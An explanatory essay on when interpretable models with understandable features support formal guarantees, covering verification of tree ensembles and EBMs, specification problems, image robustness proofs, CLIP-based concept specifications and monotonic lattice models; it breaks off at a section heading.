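# Guarantees from interpretable models with understandable features, and their limits for complex tasks

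## Interpretable models, opaque models and what a guarantee is

A machine-learning model is a function that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. A bank's model might take in an applicant's income and debts and return a probability of default. Each input is called a feature. A training program searches a family of candidate functions for one whose outputs come close to the known answers in a set of past cases. People then apply that function to new cases.

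Some of these functions are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. If that person also understands the features, they can sometimes prove how the model will behave on every input in a stated range, including combinations nobody has observed. Such proofs are attractive in medicine, credit and engineering, where a rare mistake can do serious harm, but they are easy to confuse with weaker kinds of evidence.

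### Interpretable and opaque models

An interpretable model is one whose designers have limited its form so that people can follow how it turns features into an output. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the limit into the training problem itself:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)\;+\;C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

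Here $z_i$ is one of $n$ past cases, the loss measures how badly the function $f$ does on it, and the penalty grows with, say, the number of conditions in the model. The constant $C$ sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for a simpler model.

An opaque model is too large or complicated for people to follow. The common term "black box" is broader because it also covers formulas that are merely secret. The formula behind COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, is secret, but according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the documentation suggests that people could understand the formula well enough if the company published it.

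In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) propose a practical criterion for following a model, which is that a person should be able to predict how a change in one feature would change the output. This requires human-intelligible features, meaning that the people judging the model understand what each feature represents and its plausible effect.

The simplest interpretable model is a points score. Each condition that is met adds or subtracts a whole number of points, and a table converts the total into a risk. Rudin gives an example that predicts the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and the totals range from −1 (an 11.9% risk) to 4 (a 95.3% risk).

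An additive model has curves where the score has points. It computes

$$\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

with one function for each feature and, in some versions, further functions for pairs of features. Anyone can plot these functions and look at them. In an explainable boosting machine (EBM), the training program builds each function out of many small trees.

Those trees are themselves models. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to the features until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the output. A rule list is a set of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies determines the output. Rudin's example of a rule list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

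An ensemble combines the outputs of many smaller models, often a hundred trees or more. A person can read any one of the trees but can hardly follow their combined output. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of multiplication by learned weights, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar writes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that a human has no chance of following them.

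The line between interpretable and opaque models is blurry. Molnar notes that limiting every tree in a boosted ensemble to a single question produces something like an additive model. Size also affects whether people can understand a model. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a rule with a thousand conditions is well defined, but no human can make sense of it.

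When a model is opaque, people often resort to a post-hoc explanation of its output, which a separate method produces after training. SHAP, for instance, splits a prediction into a contribution from each feature, while LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs near the case being explained.

### A test, a bound, an explanation and a proof

One example shows how different these are. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) trained models to predict where the 2011 Christchurch earthquake caused lateral spreading, in which wet ground slides sideways towards a riverbank or other free face. The models use four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking. Kumar held back 1,459 of the 7,291 sites from training.

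An ensemble of 100 trees classified 82.5% of the held-back sites correctly. This result reveals almost nothing about how the ensemble behaves in regions of the input space with little data. Only four training sites lay more than 2.5 km from a free face and had shaking below 0.35 g, and none of them had spread. The ensemble still predicts spreading for some inputs in that region, and a test on a random sample would be unlikely to detect this.

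With some assumptions, a test result yields a probabilistic bound on error. If the held-back cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, and nobody used them to choose the model, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

$$\text{true error}\ \le\ \text{observed error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $n=1{,}459$, an observed error of 17.5% and $\delta=0.05$, the extra term is about 3.2 percentage points, so the bound is 20.7%. This is a real guarantee, but it concerns an average over a population and is only as good as its assumptions. Here they are shaky: all the sites come from one earthquake, and neighbouring sites resemble each other. For a different city the bound has no force at all.

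An explanation of one output does not establish that the output is right. For a site with groundwater at 5.65 m, 1.21 km from a free face, on a 4.86% slope, with shaking of 0.51 g, the ensemble predicts a 91% probability of spreading. SHAP attributes +1.67 of the score to distance, +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope and −0.12 to groundwater. Kumar remarks that an engineer would find this reasonable. Yet earlier research had found that liquefaction (the loss of soil strength behind lateral spreading) rarely shows at the surface when the water table is deeper than three or four metres. The groundwater depth therefore makes the prediction suspect, but SHAP ranks it last of the four features. This is not an error in SHAP, which is designed to divide up the score whether or not the score is acceptable.

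To ask whether it is acceptable, someone has to write down what acceptable means. Kumar's first specification, an exact statement of required behaviour, is that the model must never predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m:

$$\forall x\in\mathcal X:\quad g>5.0\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\le 0$$

Here $g$ is groundwater depth, $\mathcal X$ is the range of inputs under study, and a positive $f(x)$ means that the model predicts spreading. In verification, a program called a solver searches $\mathcal X$ for an input that breaks the rule, and either finds one or proves that none exists. For this ensemble, it found one within a second, at a depth of 5.001 m.

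A guarantee is either a proof for every input in a stated range or a bound that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) likewise counts worst-case and probabilistic guarantees as formal ones. It does not count testing as a formal guarantee, though it calls testing crucial.

### Why a guarantee about a model is not one about the world

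Even if the solver had proved all of Kumar's specifications, the model could still be wrong about the ground in Christchurch. Kumar describes the specifications as necessary conditions only, with thresholds fitted to local data, and the proofs would hold only within the ranges of the four features.

The specification can also be wrong, and a solver will not detect the error. *AutoAssumption* (2026), on machine-checked proofs about the software behind AI systems, describes the same problem. The proof checker compares each proof with the written problem statement, so a person must still confirm that the statement captures what the field means.

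A proof about COMPAS's formula would do little to help a defendant whose record contained a typing mistake. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error.

Even the running program can differ from the model in the proof, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact while computers round them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neural networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verification tool they tried failed to catch this. These were deliberate attacks, so they don't show that ordinary rounding often matters. Kumar still took two precautions, matching the solver's thresholds to the model's number format and running every counterexample through the real model. The second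 check works only when the solver finds a counterexample, because otherwise there is nothing to run.

### Rudin's argument about faithfulness

Rudin argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque model. If the imitation were perfect, the simpler model would give the same output for every input, and there would be no reason to keep the opaque one. So when people do need the opaque model, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs, and users don't know which. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. Rudin concludes that users can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

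An explanation can match a model's outputs without matching how the model computes them, in which case it is called unfaithful. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS never uses it. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people read the computation itself.

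The argument works against explanations that try to copy a whole model, but it does not quite support Rudin's summary that "explanations must be wrong", since an explanation can be partial and exactly true. For example, anyone with access to the model can run it to check the claim "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified". Kumar goes further and proves a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model. For a given prediction of the ensemble, Kumar computes a minimal set of features that forces the prediction whatever values the others take.

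Another reply is that unfaithful explanations can still help. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the system. Rudin concedes in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) that an explanation sometimes makes it obvious that a network was using the wrong part of a picture. Neither observation shows that the explanations are faithful.

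The more important limit is that an interpretable model can still be wrong. Rudin's argument establishes that a true explanation of the model is available, but not that the model is right or that anyone has proved anything about it. Rudin and colleagues accept that interpretability doesn't make a model right, and write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself".

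Alongside the ensemble, Kumar trained an EBM with a curve for each of the four features and a table for each pair. It was right on 80.1% of the held-back sites, but it broke all four of Kumar's specifications. For one site about five metres from a free face, with groundwater at the 5 m limit, it gives an 84% probability of spreading. The groundwater curve lowers the prediction there, but the other terms outweigh it. An engineer could inspect and approve that curve without suspecting that the model's overall prediction was so high.

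### The route to a proof, and when to take it

A proof therefore needs a specification and a verification step as well as a readable model. Designers begin with features that people can understand and restrict the model to a simple form, such as a tree or a sum of curves. Someone who knows the field then writes a specification in terms of those features. Finally, the designers try to verify that the model meets the specification. If verification fails, they change the model and try again.

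The restricted form keeps the last step manageable. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) studies the largest disagreement, over all allowed inputs, between a model and a reference model that people already trust. Its method computes this exactly and efficiently for decision trees and for additive models without pair terms. For ensembles, it gives upper and lower bounds, which may not meet.

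A model that people can read is not always easy to verify. Kumar's solver took a second or less to decide each specification for the opaque ensemble, but it took 1,331 seconds to decide the rule about distant sites with weak shaking for the EBM, probably because the EBM's tables for pairs of features make the formula so large. Readability and ease of verification both tend to come from restricting a model's form, but a small enough opaque model can be easy to verify without being readable.

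Weld and Bansal's rule of thumb is that designers can confidently use additive models with pair terms when there is a medium number of human-intelligible features, and get both good performance and a model that people understand. If there are thousands or millions of features, as in images, audio or text, designers will probably need opaque models to perform well enough, and post-hoc explanations may be the only kind available. Weld and Bansal put no figure on "medium". Their main example, a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, has 56 terms to inspect, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from six with four features to 1,225 with fifty.

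This view dates from 2018, and people disputed parts of it even then. Rudin denied that interpretability generally reduces accuracy, at least where the features are meaningful. Barbiero and colleagues now call the trade-off an artefact of how people design models, and report language models that meet their conditions for interpretability and perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. This weakens the half of the rule about performance. The other half has held up better, because a specification for a model that reads text or pixels still has to refer to some features of the input, and a single pixel is of little use for this.

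## Why the guarantee depends on the features

A specification can only mention quantities that the model takes in or puts out. If a model predicts the risk of a stroke from ten clinical measurements, a doctor can demand that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises. With $b$ for blood pressure and $u$ for the other nine features, this is

$$\forall u,\ \forall b'\ge b:\quad f(b',u)\ \ge\ f(b,u)$$

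A solver can check this because every symbol refers to a feature or to the output. Now suppose that a model controls a car's brakes from a camera image, and that it must brake for every pedestrian:

$$\forall x:\quad \text{Pedestrian}(x)\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=\text{brake}$$

Here $x$ is a list of pixel values, and nobody can write down which lists show a pedestrian. A definition would have to cover people in raincoats, behind parked vans and at dusk. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) observes that writing a proper specification on raw inputs is no easier than programming a solution by hand. People train networks to recognise pedestrians because they can't write that program.

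This problem is separate from the size of the networks. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) warned in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* that formal verification did not scale to large networks and arbitrary inputs. A faster solver would help with scale, but it would still need a statement to prove.

### What makes a feature usable

Blood pressure works in a specification because doctors know what it is, how to measure it and which way it should move the risk. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, drew up a list of such properties after building models with experts in five fields. In one project, a linear model with more than 400 features gave social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case of possible child abuse. Few models are easier to read than a linear one, yet the social workers were often confused by it, mostly because of the features.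 The main properties on the list are these:

| Property | A feature has it if | A feature without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | users know what its words or codes refer to | "x12" |
| Human-worded | its wording is the most natural one for users | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | it is a real-world quantity that users can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | users have reason to believe that it relates to the outcome | parents' missing birth dates, as a sign of low risk |
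| Trackable | users can trace its value back to the raw data | an estimate that fills a gap in the data, with no flag |
| Simulatable | users could recompute its value from the raw data | "test grade over time", which might be a slope or a difference |

The child-welfare model lowered a family's predicted risk when both parents' birth dates were missing. One expert said of the missing dates, "which I can't imagine is protective". In a linear model, the sign of the coefficient already proves that missing dates never raise the predicted risk. The proof is correct, but it isn't useful until someone can say which way the risk should move. The feature might reflect how staff filled in the form.

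It is important to be able to trace each value to its source, because a proof is little help when an input is wrong, as with the typing mistakes in COMPAS records. Satellite engineers asked Zytek and colleagues to mark which sensor readings a program had filled in.

The list describes features one at a time, so it has no entry for overlap between them. It also covers only tabular data, and Zytek and colleagues leave images and text for a separate discussion.

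Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues reviewed 106 earlier papers on interpretable features and found only one that had measured interpretability by asking users. They later developed a questionnaire for this with 1,440 participants, described in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025). One group of questions covers whether people understand what a feature means and how it is measured, and the other covers whether they see why it would help predict the outcome. The scores measure how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they actually understand it.

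Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, then used the scores to choose features for two tasks: predicting which customers would leave a telephone company, and telling smokers from non-smokers by their body measurements. For each task, they shortlisted the eight or nine most informative features. They trained one ensemble of trees on the five that people found easiest to understand, and another on the five most informative. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between the two ensembles in both tasks. In the smoking task, an ensemble with all 24 body measurements reached 83.1%, against about 75.5% for either set of five, so using fewer features seems to have lowered accuracy far more than choosing understandable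 ones did.

Participants who compared explanations in pairs preferred the ones with understandable features, with an estimated probability of 64.5% in one task and 71.5% in the other. When other participants rated the explanations separately, the difference was not significant.

Even a feature that people find easy may be useless in a specification. Of the five easy features for predicting smoking, height had the most influence. Height is easy to understand and measure, but no doctor would have a view on whether taller people should get a higher predicted chance of smoking. Height probably helps because men are taller than women and, in many populations, smoke more.

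### When one feature stands in for another

Height is then a proxy, a feature that carries information about something else. Proxies can do harm when they carry information about an attribute that a decision must not depend on.

Suppose that a lender removes ethnicity, $a$, from its model. It can now prove that

$$\forall x,\ \forall a,a':\quad f(x,a)=f(x,a')$$

The proof is trivial because the model never uses $a$, and it works equally well for an opaque model that doesn't use $a$. Suppose that 80% of applicants in group A and 20% of applicants in group B live in the north of a city, and that the model approves all northern applicants and no others. It then approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the proof still holds. The proof establishes that changing the ethnicity entry in a file doesn't change the decision. It doesn't establish that the two groups have equal approval rates,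 because those rates depend on where the applicants in each group live.

Removing the most obvious proxy may not help much. Take three features, each of which matches group membership for 80% of people, independently of the others within each group. A majority vote among them matches it for

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=89.6\%$$

of people. With an interpretable model, reviewers can at least see which features it uses and ask what each might stand for. If many features each give away a little, though, none of them looks alarming. To bound the gap in approval rates, the lender needs a sample of applicants whose ethnicity it knows, so deleting ethnicity from the records altogether makes the problem harder to detect.

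### When "all else equal" describes nobody

The blood-pressure rule compares two patients who differ in blood pressure and in nothing else. Such pairs may not exist if features move together.

The telephone data contain the number of months someone has been a customer, the monthly charge and the total charged so far. One customer in the study by Rossberg and colleagues paid 96.05 a month and 1,740.70 in total, which suggests about 18 months as a customer. Suppose the company wants the predicted risk of leaving never to fall as the monthly charge rises, all else equal. The solver must then check the case of a customer of 18 months who pays 120 a month and has still paid only 1,740.70. Unless the price rose recently, no such customer exists, because 18 months at 120 would total about 2,160.

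A proof over such inputs can mislead. Take an invented model that scores the risk as

$$s=0.02\,m-0.002\,T$$

for monthly charge $m$ and total $T$. With $T$ fixed, $s$ rises with $m$, so the specification holds for every input. But someone who has paid the same charge for $n$ months has $T=nm$, and therefore

$$s=(0.02-0.002\,n)\,m$$

When $n$ is above 10, customers with a higher charge get a lower score than customers of the same standing with a lower charge. A manager who reads that predicted risk "never falls as the charge rises" would expect the opposite.

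The opposite mistake is also possible. A solver may report a violation at an impossible combination of feature values, and the designers may then make a good model worse to fix behaviour that no customer would ever trigger. In this example, they could avoid this by dropping the total or adding the constraint $T=nm$ to the solver. Weight and blood pressure also tend to rise together, but no formula links them, so any range the designers choose will probably include some impossible patients or leave out some real ones.

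### Images: robustness around a single picture

For images, nearly all combinations of pixel values are impossible in this sense, because most look like noise. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs mathematically.

Researchers therefore usually start from one picture whose correct label they know. For a picture $x$ with label $i$, they try to prove

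$$\forall x':\quad \max_k|x'_k-x_k|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F_i(x')>F_j(x')\ \text{ for all } j\ne i$$

where $F_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ and $k$ runs over the pixels. However someone alters the picture, the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This is pointwise robustness, the property that people most often prove about image networks. It is worth having, because attackers can often change a network's answer with alterations too small to see. It also avoids the need to define a pedestrian, since a person has already labelled the picture.

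The proof covers only the immediate surroundings of $x$. A new photograph of the same street will differ from the old one by far more than $\varepsilon$ in some pixels, for example where a person in a dark coat has moved slightly. Geng and colleagues showed the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by altering a training image of a 1. They changed no pixel by more than 0.2, and the network labelled the result an 8. Any valid proof around that training image must therefore be limited to a radius below 0.2. That image was the closest training image to an unseen 1 from the test set, but the two were much further apart than 0.2. Such neighbourhoods around the training images covered 0% of the test images.

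Geng and colleagues proposed describing a region by the network's internal activity instead. They recorded which neurons were on and which off for nearly all training images of a digit, and proved that any input with the same pattern gets that digit's label. Such patterns covered up to 84% of test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes a search for the smallest patterns that still allow a proof, because a pattern with fewer conditions can cover more unseen inputs.

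These are real proofs about unseen pictures, but the pattern comes from the network being examined. Testing is still needed to check whether every picture with the pattern for 1 actually shows a 1. The pattern common to all training images of a 0 fits 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, but also 20 images of other digits. A stricter pattern fits only one image of another digit but misses about a fifth of the zeros.

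### Specifications in named concepts

Mangal and colleagues tried to bring human vocabulary back into the specification by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well the caption fits.

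Their specification language, Con<sub>spec</sub>, has two kinds of basic statement. One is that the network assigns an image to a class, and the other is that one concept is more strongly present in the image than another. Users combine these with "and", "or" and "not". For example,

$$\text{predict}(\text{truck})\ \Rightarrow\ \text{wheels}>\text{ears}$$

requires that whenever the network answers "truck", the image shows wheels more strongly than ears.

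To give "wheels" a mathematical meaning, they looked inside the vision network, a ResNet18. Its first part, the encoder, turns an image into 512 numbers, $w$. Its last part, the head, is a single linear layer that turns $w$ into ten class scores. Mangal and colleagues fitted a matrix $M$ and a vector $d$ so that $Mw+d$ came as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. For each concept they averaged CLIP's embeddings of captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object", which gave a direction $q$. The statement "wheels > ears" then means

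$$\cos(Mw+d,\ q_{\text{wheels}})\ >\ \cos(Mw+d,\ q_{\text{ears}})$$

The length of $Mw+d$ cancels, which leaves a linear inequality in $w$. Since the head is linear too, a solver needs only seconds to find a $w$ that breaks the rule or to prove that the chosen range contains none. It does not need to analyze the encoder, the largest part of the network.

Mangal and colleagues tested this on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and wings marked by people. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. For each class, they paired every relevant attribute with every irrelevant one and wrote a rule that the relevant one should be stronger. This gave 522 rules, 72 of them for trucks. They tried to prove only the rules that held for more than 95% of training images. For each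 class, the solver searched a box bounded by the smallest and largest values that each of the 512 numbers took among images the network had put in that class.

The rules held only in small regions. Smaller boxes, built from groups of similar images, had milder violations than the large ones. Two boxes for trucks and one for cars had no violations, but each contained only one valid input. Mangal and colleagues compare their results to proofs of pointwise robustness.

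### The assumption that the mapping is right

A successful proof would still depend on $M$, $d$ and the caption directions. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to this mapping, which they checked statistically. Most of the expected rules held on test images, but those about text on trucks often failed. In one direct mismatch, CLIP correctly classified a photograph as a plane, but classified it as a ship when given the vision network's embedding of the same photograph through the mapping.

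CLIP matches words to images imperfectly. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) argues that words are ambiguous and that CLIP can be imprecise about things that look alike, such as a circle and an octagon. It adds that the method reads only one layer, while simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers. Words visible in an image can also distort the result, because they compete with the visual evidence in CLIP's similarity scores (*Not What You Asked For*, 2026). In concept bottleneck models, which compute their output from named concepts, a concept's value may likewise not mean what its name suggests.

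Barbiero and colleagues offer an exact standard for shared meaning, which requires that any change a person judges to strengthen a concept also raise the model's score for it. For example, adding wheels to any picture should raise the score for "wheels". A test set can reveal violations of this standard but can't prove that there are none.

A mapping of this kind also makes the specification refer to the embedding instead of the actual pedestrian. The rule for the car would become "if the embedding looks like 'pedestrian', brake". If the encoder fails to detect someone in dark clothes, the condition is false, and the car obeys the rule even if it drives on.

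*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, uses the mapping for statistics rather than proofs. It examines 145 test images that the vision network misclassified and CLIP did not, and traces 61 of the errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. It also presents a warning system that caught 68% of images altered by one common attack and wrongly flagged 21% of unaltered ones. It is unclear how well the system detects ordinary mistakes, because the reported detection rates for individual classes run from 50% to 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported overall rate of 16%.

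Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, returned to proofs, this time about CLIP's own classifications. They start from one image, say of a gyoza dumpling, and two captions that differ in one attribute, such as "triangular". The two caption embeddings span a plane. Rotating the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane by an angle $\varphi$ stands for making the dumpling more triangular, while the rest of the embedding stays fixed. The lead of one label over another is then

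$$A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C$$

with constants that anyone can compute from the embeddings, so the angles at which the label changes follow exactly. In their example the answer remains "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

This proof also assumes that moving the embedding corresponds to changing the picture. Yang and colleagues allow for an error of up to $\delta$ in the embedding, and the label is guaranteed not to change wherever its lead over each other label exceeds $\delta$ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings. However, they did not measure $\delta$ for real pictures. When they compared their certificates with sequences of real photographs, the share of the range over which the label stayed the same often agreed closely, but it differed by about 27 percentage points on average for changes of viewpoint in pictures of aircraft.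 Each certificate also starts from one given image.

A different approach applies the specification to what a model writes about an image. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a model lists its findings from a medical image and then gives a diagnosis. A program translates the findings into logic, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under rules that a language model drafted and clinicians corrected. The specification can use medical terms because the findings are already written in them. The guarantee covers only the step from findings to diagnosis, and it holds only if the translation is correct. A report that misses a fracture still passes if its diagnosis follows from the findings it lists.

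## Additive and monotonic models: guarantees read from the formula

Clinical and financial records rarely need a mapping from pixels to concepts, because their columns already have names such as age, income or blood pressure. For models of such records, a few useful guarantees take little more than addition. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum in an additive model gives the log-odds of the predicted probability $p$:

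$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The log-odds are zero when $p$ is 50% and rise whenever $p$ rises.

### How an EBM learns its terms

To train an EBM, the program first sorts each feature's values into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of past cases. Each feature has a curve that starts at zero. The program fits a shallow decision tree that may use only the first feature, multiplies the tree's output by a small factor, and adds the result to that feature's curve. The next tree may use only the second feature, and it fits the remaining error. After the last feature, the program starts another round with the first. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that protects the privacy of the people in the data. The version's default settings are 32 bins, trees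 with at most three leaves, a factor of 0.01 and 300 rounds.

Each feature therefore gets 300 trees, but nobody has to read them. A tree that uses only age adds a number to each age bin, so the program can sum all 300 into a single table of 32 numbers, which is the age curve.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that first builds the best model it can from single features. It then ranks every possible pair of features by how much of the remaining error the pair could explain, and adds the top few to the model. The paper's model of pneumonia deaths had 46 features, which make 1,035 possible pairs, and the method kept ten. Each pair's term is a grid of numbers that people can view as a heat map.

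### Range, independence and direction

Take an invented model of a patient's risk of dying, with no pairs. The intercept $\beta_0$ is −3. The age term ranges from 0 to 1.5, the oxygen term from 0 to 2 and the breathing-rate term from 0 to 1.2. The log-odds $s$ then lie between −3 and

$$-3+1.5+2+1.2=1.7$$

and since $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, the predicted risk always lies between 4.7% and 84.6%. This holds for combinations of values that no past patient had. It even holds for typing errors if the model is an EBM, because an age of 400 simply lands in the top age bin. A linear term, which has no top bin, would keep growing.

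Suppose the worst oxygen band gets the full 2 points. Any patient in that band then has log-odds of at least −1, so their predicted risk is at least 26.9%, however young they are. A doctor might well want a guarantee like this. The same arithmetic also shows that the model can't predict a risk above 84.6%, which is a weakness because some patients are almost certain to die.

If a feature appears in no term, changing it can't change the output. An additive model without pairwise terms also guarantees that a given feature value adds the same amount to the log-odds for every patient, though the change in probability depends on the patient's other features. Moving from the best oxygen band to the worst raises the risk by 22 percentage points (from 4.7% to 26.9%) for a patient with the lowest age and breathing terms, but by 42 points (from 42.6% to 84.6%) for a patient with the highest ones.

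To check the direction of a feature's effect, compare two patients who differ only in $x_j$. With $s(x_j,u)$ for the log-odds and $u$ for all the other features, every other term cancels:

$$s(x_j',u)-s(x_j,u)=f_j(x_j')-f_j(x_j)$$

The model is therefore monotonic in a feature exactly when that feature's curve is. Proving that a 32-bin curve is monotonic takes 31 comparisons between neighbouring bins, which anyone can make by looking at the plot.

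### What pairs change

If the invented model also has a grid for age and oxygen, with entries from −0.8 to 0.5, adding up the extremes still gives a valid range, now 2.2% to 90.0%. But there may be no patient who reaches these limits. For example, if the −0.8 applies only to the oldest patients, it always occurs with an age term of 1.5. To find the exact range, a program has to try every combination of age and oxygen, which means 1,024 combinations if each feature has 32 bins. If grids link ten features to one another, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, and a solver has to rule most of them out without trying them.

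The floor for patients in the worst oxygen band is easier to recompute. The crude bound falls from 26.9% to 14.2%, and one pass along that band's row of the grid gives the exact floor. For the model to be independent of a feature, that feature now has to be absent from every grid as well as from the curves.

Direction is harder to see but still cheap to check. Suppose that the age curve rises by 0.3 from one bin to the next, while the grid falls by 0.5 for patients with low oxygen. The predicted risk of those patients falls with age even though the age curve rises. For a feature $i$ that appears in several grids, the model never falls between neighbouring bins $a$ and $a'$ if and only if

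$$f_i(a')-f_i(a)+\sum_{j}\min_{x_j}\big[f_{ij}(a',x_j)-f_{ij}(a,x_j)\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

provided that every combination of the other features counts as possible. Each grid involves a different second feature, so the program can look for the worst case in each grid separately. It needs a few thousand subtractions, but a person looking at the age curve alone would miss the problem.

That curve is not even unique, because someone could subtract any function of age from it and add the same function to every row of the grid without changing any prediction. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) describes a neural additive model, GAMI-Net, with a constraint that keeps a pair's term from absorbing the effects of its single features. The constraint makes the plots easier to trust but doesn't make them monotonic. Sudjianto and Zhang give GAMI-Net two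 out of four stars for monotonicity, meaning that designers can enforce it only roughly.

### Lattices

Some problems need more than pairs. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, found a way to let many features interact while still guaranteeing direction. Their model, a lattice, first rescales each feature to lie between 0 and 1. It stores one output value for each corner of the resulting square, cube or higher-dimensional cube, and computes everything in between by interpolation. With two features,

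$$f(x_1,x_2)=\theta_{00}(1-x_1)(1-x_2)+\theta_{10}\,x_1(1-x_2)+\theta_{01}(1-x_1)x_2+\theta_{11}\,x_1x_2$$

Each $\theta$ is the model's output at a corner, so people can read it directly. The slope in the first feature is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=(1-x_2)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00})+x_2(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$$

This is a weighted average of the rises along two opposite edges of the square. If neither edge falls, the average can't be negative. If one edge falls, the model's output falls along that whole edge. So the model is monotonic exactly when its corner values are ordered. Gupta and colleagues prove this for any number of features.

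One of their examples has the corner values $\theta_{00}=0$, $\theta_{10}=1$ and $\theta_{01}=\theta_{11}=0.4$. The model is monotonic in the first feature, because one edge rises from 0 to 1 and the other stays at 0.4. It is not monotonic in the second feature, because one edge rises from 0 to 0.4 but the other drops from 1 to 0.4. The slope in the second feature is $0.4-x_1$, which is negative when $x_1$ is above 0.4.

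The conditions are simple inequalities between pairs of numbers, so the training program can impose them from the start. The guarantee then holds for whatever values training produces.

The drawback is that lattices grow exponentially with the number of features. A lattice with $D$ features has $2^D$ corners, and making it monotonic in every feature requires $D\,2^{D-1}$ inequalities, one for each edge. That is 12 for three features and 10,485,760 for twenty. The case studies of Gupta and colleagues stop at sixteen features. For larger problems, designers can add up many small lattices that each use a few of the features, as Zhao, Louidor and colleagues (2022) do in *Global Optimization Networks*. A sum of monotonic functions is monotonic, and a hundred lattices of four features each need only 3,200 inequalities. Zhao and colleagues also derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a function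 with a single peak, which suits quantities such as the dose of a medicine, where both too little and too much do harm.

Designers can also stack lattices in layers. In *Interpretable Set Functions*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) alternate layers of one-feature curves, weighted sums and lattices. If the first layer's outputs never fall when a feature rises, and each later layer's outputs never fall when its inputs rise, then the model's output never falls when that feature rises, however many layers there are.

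In one experiment, a model predicted the sales of luxury products from customer reviews, with the constraint that a higher star rating in any review could never lower the prediction. The model learned to treat two stars as no better than one and three as about the same as four, so the main distinction was between five stars and anything less. The guarantee allows this because it only rules out a decrease in the prediction when a rating rises.

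Each added layer makes it harder for a person to follow how the features combine, but the guarantee about direction is as strong as before.

### Monotonic networks

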